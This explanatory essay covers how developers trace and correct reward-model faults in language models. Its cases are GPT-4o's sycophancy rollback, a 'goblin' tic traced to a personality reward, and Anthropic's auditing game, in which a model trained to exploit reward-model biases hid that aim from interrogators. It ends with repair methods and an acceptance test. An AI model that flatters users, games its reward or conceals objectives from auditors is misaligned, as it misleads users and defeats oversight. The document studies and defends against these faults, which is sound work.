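After a release, the developer often sees a fault in the model's answers before anyone knows the cause. The developer then has to trace the fault from the answers to the rewards, and from the rewards to whoever or whatever assigned them. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations. Outsiders could observe both faults, but they can't inspect OpenAI's rewards or training data, so the evidence about causes comes almost entirely from the company.

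### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained at once that it flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. The model replied that it "has potential". OpenAI listed worse effects, including answers that fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

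OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down.

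Testing each change separately can miss this, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the old combined reward scores flattering answers 0.5 lower than frank ones, and each of three changes raises the flattering answers' relative score by 0.2. If the base policy gives flattering answers 30% of the time and β = 4, the trained policy gives them 5% of the time under the old reward, 11% after any one change and 39% after all three. Someone who tested the changes one at a time would see a rise of six points for each and might accept it.

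Before the release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

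The A/B test was a poor way to settle the question because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to the approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win. If users enjoy flattery, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study did, it will score well on both the reward and the test. The experts' reading was the only check OpenAI describes that didn't depend on users' approval and could also reveal a fault nobody had listed in advance.

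In a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm most of this sequence but differ from OpenAI on the warning. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but the employees' account suggests a more specific warning. Four employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose.

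The explanation of the cause has less support. OpenAI published no weights or score differences, and it does not report training the same update without the thumbs signal. Withdrawing the update shows that something in it made the flattery worse, but not which part. The April changes can't explain all of the flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version from late March was also sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

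### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The second case involved overused words, which are much easier to count than flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

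The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which conversations contained them. At the time, ChatGPT offered several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities.

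The Nerdy prompt might have produced the word without a reward for it. To check, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

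Answers that contain a word should be compared only with answers to the same task that don't. Suppose fantasy stories average 3 points and answers to tax questions average 1, whether or not they mention goblins. If 50 of 100 stories and 5 of 100 tax answers mention goblins, then across both tasks the answers with goblins average 2.8 points and the others 1.7. The reward seems to favour goblins even though mentioning them has no effect on any score.

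OpenAI does not report the number of datasets, the size of the score differences, or whether people, a model or both assigned the scores. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's explanation does not confirm this. The published account therefore traces the fault to the reward signal, but not to the judgements behind it.

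Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful throughout, in which case the style could be raising the reward and the word itself might have no effect. Either the word or the style would explain the rise, because training amplifies whatever correlates with high scores in the policy's answers, as the covariance formula shows. OpenAI could test which one matters by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again.

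### Why removing the personality did not end the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creature words in GPT-5.4 fell. But a third of all mentions had come from conversations without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI had tracked the words during training both with and without the prompt, and their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

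This kind of growth is easy to overlook. Suppose 7.8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of all other answers mention a goblin, and then both rates quadruple, to 31.2% and 0.4%. Nerdy answers still account for two thirds of all mentions, so the breakdown by personality looks the same, even though the other answers now mention goblins four times as often.

Rewarding an answer under one prompt can affect answers under another because the same network produces both. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, cite the goblin case as a motivation for measuring how far such habits spread. They fine-tuned copies of two small open models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. They then tested the resulting 120 models under other prompts. A goblin habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" appeared under many other prompts,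 while one learned under some of the more unusual prompts mostly stayed there. In general, a habit spread less when the training prompt had moved the network's internal activity further from its state without a system prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

Earlier training also affected how closely a habit stayed tied to one prompt. Zhao and colleagues first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a playful prompt as it did without one. They then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt. Sycophancy was 26 percentage points more common under that prompt than under the others when they skipped the first stage, but only about 6 points more common when they included it. The gap for goblins shrank less, from 62 points to 51. These models learned by imitating examples and had no reward for goblins, so the experiment does not reproduce what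 happened at OpenAI. It does suggest that a habit confined to one personality in one model may not stay confined to it in the next.

The habit could also spread through the training data. Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation. Once the reward had made goblins more common, more of them appeared in these examples, and a later model could learn the word without any reward for it. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but that most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

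OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy conversations excluded, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality. How much of the habit came from the reused answers and how much from the reward is still unclear, because OpenAI does not report training a version with only one of the two removed.

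For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction never to mention these creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) notes that people had found this line before OpenAI explained it. The instruction did not change the network, and OpenAI published a command that let users launch Codex without the instruction.

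### A fault planted on purpose

Successful investigations can't show how many other faults go unnoticed. Anthropic therefore built a model with a known fault and asked four teams to investigate it, an exercise it calls an auditing game. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the experiment.

The fault was a hidden tendency to exploit the biases of reward models. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about 52 such biases. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to responses that recommend films, encourage people to vote or include needless decimal places. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on the biases and to hide that it was doing so. The researchers left a few biases out of this second stage. If the model exploited those too, it had learned something more general than a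 list of habits, because it was applying what it had read to biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

Direct questions were of limited use because the model had learned to conceal its aim, but two indirect methods occasionally worked. Some information about the biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when the researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person text about an assistant with strange habits. Anthropic writes that methods from the game later informed its audits of models intended for release.

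People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore repeated it with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. A single agent found the hidden aim in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to hold on to early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were those for searching the training data by meaning and inspecting the network. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so their success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

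In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same fault in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The model also exploited biases left out of the DPO data. After further training to resist interrogation, it almost never admitted its aim, even to a questioner who already knew it. Both indirect methods also failed.

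The researchers had more success when they looked inside the network. A sparse autoencoder built for the original Llama contained a feature that became active at the words where the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding decimals. It also became active on the documents about reward models. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team to the answer.

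Researchers know what the planted fault is, so they can use it to compare tools and count failures. If a method misses this fault in most attempts, a clean result from it is weak evidence that another model is sound. The 42% does not estimate how many natural faults an audit would find. The model with the planted fault was trained on documents that describe the fault, and a search of the training data can find them. The link between goblins and a reward for playfulness could form without any document in OpenAI's data explaining it. But nobody had trained GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 to hide anything, and users noticed both faults without special tools.

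### Working backwards from a behaviour

The goblin investigation provides most of the steps for tracing a fault, in order, and the other cases show where steps need to be added. Suppose parents report that a released model praises whatever they have already done for a feverish child.

1. Make the behaviour countable. "Too flattering" is hard to count, but two paediatricians can agree fairly well on whether an answer endorses a treatment that guidelines advise against. To find faults nobody has reported, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's written standards for its models. One model, for example, had ended almost every message with the same offer over eight turns. This method will probably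 miss flattery that users enjoy, so experts should also read a random sample.

2. Find where it concentrates. Calculate the rate per answer for each model version, personality, language and topic, and with memory on and off. Totals mislead, because a setting with few users can have a high rate and still contribute few cases.

3. Compare rewards on the same task. Sample many answers to each prompt, divide them into those that endorse the bad treatment and those that do not, and average the score differences over prompts. Do this for every reward signal separately and for the weighted sum. In the GPT-4o case, such a comparison could have shown whether the thumbs signal favoured flattery and whether the primary signal still outweighed it. Then edit some answers so that only the endorsement changes, as in the tests of reward models before training.

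4. Test for spread. Ask the same questions with and without the condition in which the reward applied, at several points during training. Record the rates themselves as well as their growth, since a fourfold rise from 0.1% and a fourfold rise from 10% call for different responses.

5. Search the data for later models. Look through fine-tuning examples and preference pairs for the behaviour and its relatives, as OpenAI did when it found the raccoons. A clean search is not a guarantee. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to write lists of invented words or numbers, with a judge that secretly favoured one animal. The lists could not contain the animals' names, yet in 17 of 46 valid set-ups the trained model's own preference moved towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, on the order of a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals'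 names, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

6. Recheck the next model before its release, with the same count and enough answers. If one answer in 1,000 shows the fault, a test of 500 answers will miss it entirely 61% of the time, while a test of 3,000 will miss it only 5% of the time. If the developer can afford it, she should also train a small version with only the suspected reward removed and another with only the affected data removed. If the fault disappears in one and persists in the other, she knows which of the two to correct.

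## Correcting the reward without moving the fault elsewhere

A developer who has traced a fault to the reward can change the data, the reward model or the training. Each change can remove the fault she measured without improving the trained model, because the model responds to the whole reward, not just the part she corrected. The repairs below are for a learned score that consistently favours something it should not, such as length or agreement. Corrected losses for random errors and better grouping for rubrics address other problems.

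### Repairs in the data

More comparisons of the same kind would leave the weight on length at 0.3, so the developer needs pairs that weaken the correlation between length and quality. If she adds pairs in which the longer answer is worse until the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the same formula gives a weight of 0.09. Such pairs are rare among ordinary answers, so finding and judging them takes expert time.

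New labels from the same experts will also repeat the mistakes they share. A verifier could highlight every sentence that recommends a medicine before the paediatrician chooses. In the earlier example, half of the experts who would have chosen the short fever answer missed the aspirin, and the long answer scored 0.19 higher. If highlighting reduces the share who miss it to one in ten, the short answer wins 81% of comparisons and scores 1.46 higher. But an expert who relies on the highlighting may skim the rest, so the developer should plant some faults that the verifier does not mark and check whether the expert still finds them.

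Edited pairs need less judgement because if an editor inserts the aspirin advice into a sound answer, the original is clearly better. The developer can pad the original in half of these pairs and the faulty version in the other half, so length no longer predicts the winner. The published method RRM instead pairs a prompt with answers to other prompts and counts the misplaced answer as the loser. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, RRM's guarantee depends on that labelling rule and on assumptions about what causes approval.

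For some edits, neither version is better. The short fever answer and a padded copy with the same advice should get the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, call such a pair a tie and train on it by naming each answer the winner half of the time. If $m$ is the difference between the two scores, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

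which is lowest at $m=0$. Its slope, $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$, determines how hard the tie pushes the scores together. The slope is 0.12 at a difference of 0.5 and 0.38 at a difference of 2, and it never exceeds 0.5. A tie that already has equal scores has no effect on training.

Earlier methods add many artificial pairs, which increases the compute needed for training, so Moya and colleagues looked for the ties worth keeping. They work with DPO, where the scores are the policy's implied rewards. Their more exact rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the policy's reliance on surface features. Some ties increase that reliance, because the rest of the policy adjusts at the same time. The rule requires the curvature of the training loss, which takes a lot of compute to estimate for a large network.

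The less demanding rule picks the ties with the largest score differences. Moya and colleagues prove that no other rule based only on these differences does better on average if the surface differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern as in the original data. The proof covers simple policies and small amounts of added training. In experiments that also included language models, targeted selection reduced reliance about as much as random selection did with more ties.

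The developer still has to know which feature to vary and be able to vary it without changing the content. If padding an answer introduces a mistake, the reward model can be right to score the two versions far apart. Selecting pairs with large score differences will tend to pick out these faulty ties, so an expert should read the selected pairs before training. If someone wrongly labelled a fever answer with a dosing table as equal to one without it, training would remove the credit the table deserves.

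### Repairs inside the reward model

The simplest repair to the reward model subtracts a feature's estimated contribution. The developer regresses the scores on an audit set against length and other features, then uses

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-b\,\ell(x,y),$$

where $b$ is the coefficient for length. If the old score is $q+0.3\,\ell$ and the regression finds $b=0.3$, only quality remains. The correction is cheap and needs no new labels, but it depends on the audit set.

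*Reward Bias Substitution* retested a published variant that fits a smooth curve to score against length and subtracts the curve. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between length and score across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-N and policy training compare answers to the same prompt. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers within prompts, and for three of them the within-prompt correlation was further from zero than before.

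In the goblin example, pooling different tasks made a preference appear where none existed. Pooling can also hide a real preference for long answers, if the prompts that call for them are harder and the answers therefore score lower overall.

On school mathematics problems, all five corrected models tended to score longer answers to the same prompt higher, and this bias grew after the correction in the four strongest. Best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. The researchers also retested the method from *One Bias After Another*, which removes a direction from the network's internal activity. Quality still improved for four of the five reward models, but not in every setting. Three of the researchers had worked on that method.

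A more ambitious repair tries to separate the features that cause approval from those that merely accompany it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one version, CausalRM. It splits the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score only from the "causal" part. Training limits how much information that part can hold. A second predictor learns to predict the experts' choices from the other part, while the network learns to make those predictions fail. A third component learns to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that the network cannot simply discard information.

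To test CausalRM, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.77 for the phrase alone. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared in 30% of both the preferred and the rejected answers.

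| Average accuracy on HH-RLHF | Trained on the original data | Trained and tested with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

If the standard model had followed the phrase whenever only one answer contained it, and had otherwise been as accurate as before, it would have scored about 62%. It scored lower, which suggests that the phrase also kept the model from learning other things, perhaps because the phrase already explained most of the choices.

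The policies trained on CausalRM's scores did better too. On two sets of mathematics problems, they solved an average of 74.0%, compared with 67.8% for policies trained with the standard reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative. In dialogue, a language-model judge preferred the CausalRM policy's answer in 55% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 12%. CausalRM needs extra components and four weights that someone has to set, and on one of the mathematics sets it predicted choices slightly less accurately than the standard model.

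The method cannot guarantee everything its name implies. If length predicts the experts' choices, the second predictor can use it, so training pushes length out of the "non-causal" part. The reconstruction requirement may then push it into the part that sets the score. Only the limit on information works against this, and a simple cue such as length takes little information to encode. Yang and colleagues did find that their scores hardly varied with length on mathematics problems. The planted phrase was an easy case because it is always the same few words and does not endorse anything the user believes.

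The developer can also suppress selected internal features while the reward model scores, without changing its parameters, as Sun and colleagues did with formatting. This improved accuracy on the hardest RM-Bench comparisons but lowered it by 5.1 points on average on the easy ones, where the right answer has the better formatting. Accuracy changed by only about one point when both answers had the same formatting, so most of the loss on easy comparisons probably came from removing the formatting shortcut, which had favored the right answer.

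Features found in one reward model did not transfer safely to the others. When Sun and colleagues suppressed the same features in a model called Tulu, its accuracy rose from 34% to 62% on the hard comparisons but fell from 92% to 54% on the easy ones. A cruder method, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the network's activity, was worse. It raised one model's accuracy from 47% to 82% on the hard comparisons but lowered it from 89% to 21% on the easy ones, because the model now scored plain answers higher even when they were wrong. Testing only on the hard comparisons would have missed this damage.

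### Penalties during training

A penalty is subtracted from the reward model's score during training, and the reward model itself stays unchanged. A length penalty, for example, subtracts a fixed amount for every 100 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. This is simple, but the developer has to choose the amount.

Shapira and colleagues derive how much to penalize agreement. They find the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that endorse false beliefs no more often than the base policy. Developers can train this policy by subtracting an agreement penalty from the reward.

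For a single prompt, the size of the penalty follows from the averages $m_1$ and $m_0$ in the earlier calculation. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $m_1/m_0$. Subtracting $c$ from the score of every endorsing answer multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta c}$, so the odds stay at their original level if

$$c=\frac1\beta\,\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, no penalty is needed. If every endorsing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.5 at any β. In the earlier example with a few unusually charming endorsements, the penalty is zero at β = 0.5, 0.86 at β = 2 and 1.42 at β = 4. The developer therefore has to recalculate the penalty whenever she changes the optimisation strength.

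The penalty keeps endorsement at its original rate, so a base policy that endorses the aspirin in 30% of its answers still does so after training. It also subtracts the same amount from every endorsing answer, so the reward still ranks those answers in the same order. In the example, 10% of endorsements are charming before training, and 98% are after training at β = 2 with the penalty in place. A parent who receives an endorsement then almost always receives the most persuasive kind.

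Someone also has to decide which beliefs are false, and the errors of whatever model makes these decisions become part of the reward.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

An experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a correction can cause a new fault. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and a KL penalty that corresponds to β = 50. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. At each setting, they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps.

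| Measure | Lowest penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

In the last row, 0.5 means the model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy. The policies trained without a length penalty stayed at the original model's level on confidence and open questions, so the decline was caused by the penalty rather than by ordinary training on the same reward.

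The researchers conclude that the length penalty shifted the pressure of training towards confidence. This is plausible, because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score it lower. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have approved the result. But the rise in stated confidence is small next to the 15-point fall in accuracy, so the model may have become overconfident mainly because its answers got worse and its stated confidence did not fall to match. The penalty may also have cut explanations that helped the model reach the right answer. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that one led to the other. It also used only one small policy and one reward model.

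Length and sycophancy can also be linked. The researchers examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty on such replies could therefore favour endorsement, although this effect did not appear in the training experiment.

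### Five possible outcomes of a repair

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies repairs by comparing a policy trained on the old reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The class depends on whether the true quality of the answers changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one shifted. A spurious feature is roughly what this reference calls a surface cue.

| Quality of the policy's answers | No other spurious feature shifted | Another spurious feature shifted |
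|---|---|---|
| Better | Success (R0) | Contaminated success (a sub-case of R0) |
| Unchanged | No visible effect (R3) | Neutral substitution (R1) |
| Worse | Overcorrection (R2) | Harmful substitution (R1) |

A fifth class, R4, covers corrections whose outcome depends on the audit set used to fit them. For example, a length correction might succeed if the developer fits it to human judgements but fail if she fits it to a language model's. The length-penalty experiment falls under harmful substitution.

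### Why audit-set scores cannot tell them apart

The central theorem of *Reward Bias Substitution* is that no score calculated on an audit set can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the audit set includes the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four cases with different starting policies and everything else the same, including the audit set, the reward, the correction and β. Every audit-set score is then the same in all four cases, but the trained policies fall into different classes.

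A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose the old reward is $q+0.3\,\ell$ and the correction removes the second term. Length, confidence and quality are uncorrelated in the audit set, so the correction looks perfect there. If all three follow normal distributions among the starting policy's answers, switching from the old reward to the new one changes the average of any feature $f$ after training by

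$$-0.3\,\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(f,\ell).$$

The change depends on which features correlate with length in the starting policy's answers. The four outcomes below are for β = 1, standard deviations of 1, and correlations of +0.5 or −0.5.

| In the starting policy, longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0 | +0.15 | Success |
| Worse and less confident | +0.15 | +0.15 | Contaminated success |
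| Better and less confident | +0.15 | −0.15 | Harmful substitution |
| Better | 0 | −0.15 | Overcorrection |

Adding more pairs to the audit set, or a category for sycophancy, would not reveal these correlations if the pairs came from other models, as they do in RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The paper also cites a study in which the reward model with the highest score on the original RewardBench trained the weakest policy.

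The theorem applies when the audit set differs from the starting policy's answers. If the developer samples answers from that policy and has experts judge them, she can measure the correlations in the table and predict the changes with the covariance formula from the section on training. This works well for light training. At high β, the answers that come to dominate may be too rare to appear in the sample, so she has to train a policy or use best-of-N and look at the results.

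The researchers then examined 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none had enough evidence to certify success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the decline appeared only in the researchers' own retests. Twelve others reported better answers from the trained policy but did not measure the other features needed for the argument. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's quality at all, and none of the 30 measured its confidence. Many of these corrections may still have worked.

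### What the argument assumes

The classes depend on a list of spurious features. A feature is spurious, by the paper's definition, if it adds no information about an answer's true quality once you know the prompt and the other listed features. This requires each feature to be able to vary while the others stay the same. Length and agreement can vary roughly independently, but a very short answer can't contain many headings.

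Preference data cannot determine which features belong on the list. The dosing table showed that length is partly informative, so length is relevant under the definition. A policy that shifts towards unnecessary length therefore does not count as substitution, and the researchers acknowledge that their method will miss such cases.

The paper's main example has the same difficulty. Before the penalty, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, which suggests confidence is informative. If that also holds among different answers to the same question, confidence is not spurious by the paper's definition, and the experiment shows overcorrection instead of substitution. The developer should reject the penalty in either case because accuracy fell, but the remedy may differ.

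The paper's positive result is that measuring the trained policies' answers is enough to identify the class. This is almost true by definition, because the classes are defined by changes in true quality and in the listed spurious features, and the proof assumes that both can be measured. In practice, the developer started without a reliable measure of quality. A test with four features can show only that the fault did not move to any of those four. It also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became more sycophantic with frightened parents and less so with calm ones. Measured changes are never exactly zero, so someone has to decide how large a change must be to count.

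### An acceptance test for the fever reward

Suppose the developer has subtracted length from the reward that favoured the long fever answer. The following test extends the checklist in *Reward Bias Substitution* with new experts and limits set in advance.

1. Collect about 1,000 questions from parents that played no part in training or in fitting the correction. Some should need only a short answer and others a dosing table. Include exceptions such as Kawasaki disease, and write a second version of 300 questions in which the parent states a false belief, such as that aspirin is safe for her daughter.

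2. Choose at least two starting policies from different model families. For each, select answers with best-of-16 using the old reward and the new one. This requires no training and exposes some failures cheaply. If the new reward passes, train policies on both rewards at the planned β, with at least three random seeds each. That makes 12 training runs for two starting policies.

3. Report how widely the scores are spread before and after the correction. A smaller spread acts like a lower β, so the new policy may look better only because it changed less. A further comparison with the new scores rescaled to the old spread can separate the two effects.

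4. Measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy on the answers that the policies produce, separately for each kind of question and each starting policy.

5. Show paediatricians the answers from the old and new policies in random order, without saying which reward produced them. These paediatricians should not have supplied the training labels. Plant some faults among the answers, and ask the paediatricians to note anything else that many of the new answers have in common.

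Before seeing any results, the developer writes down what would count as failure. The limits below are examples.

| Measure | The correction fails if |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The results cannot rule out a loss of more than 3 percentage points, or dangerous advice becomes more common |
| Length | Answers to simple questions do not get shorter, or answers that need a dosing table lose it |
| Confidence | The share of wrong statements made without any hedge rises by more than 2 points |
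| Sycophancy | Stating a false belief raises the rate of endorsement by at least 2 points more than under the old reward |
| Blind comparison | The experts prefer the old policy's answers more often than the new policy's |

The test needs enough questions to check the limits. If about 90% of answers are correct, 300 independent answers from each policy give a margin of error of nearly 5 points for the difference, so a real loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 answers from each, the margin is about 2.6 points. Comparing the two policies' answers to the same questions usually narrows it further. The limits for confidence and sycophancy apply to fewer answers, so checking them may require several samples per question.

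The correction has to pass with every starting policy the developer plans to use it with. If it passes with only some, she can approve it only for those, and she should test again before using the reward with a new model.

If quality falls, she can repeat the test after subtracting only a quarter, half or three quarters of the estimated length effect. If one of these versions does better than the old reward, the original correction was too large. If none does, length was probably correlated with content the experts cared about, and she will need new comparisons or edited pairs that distinguish a useful dosing table from padding.
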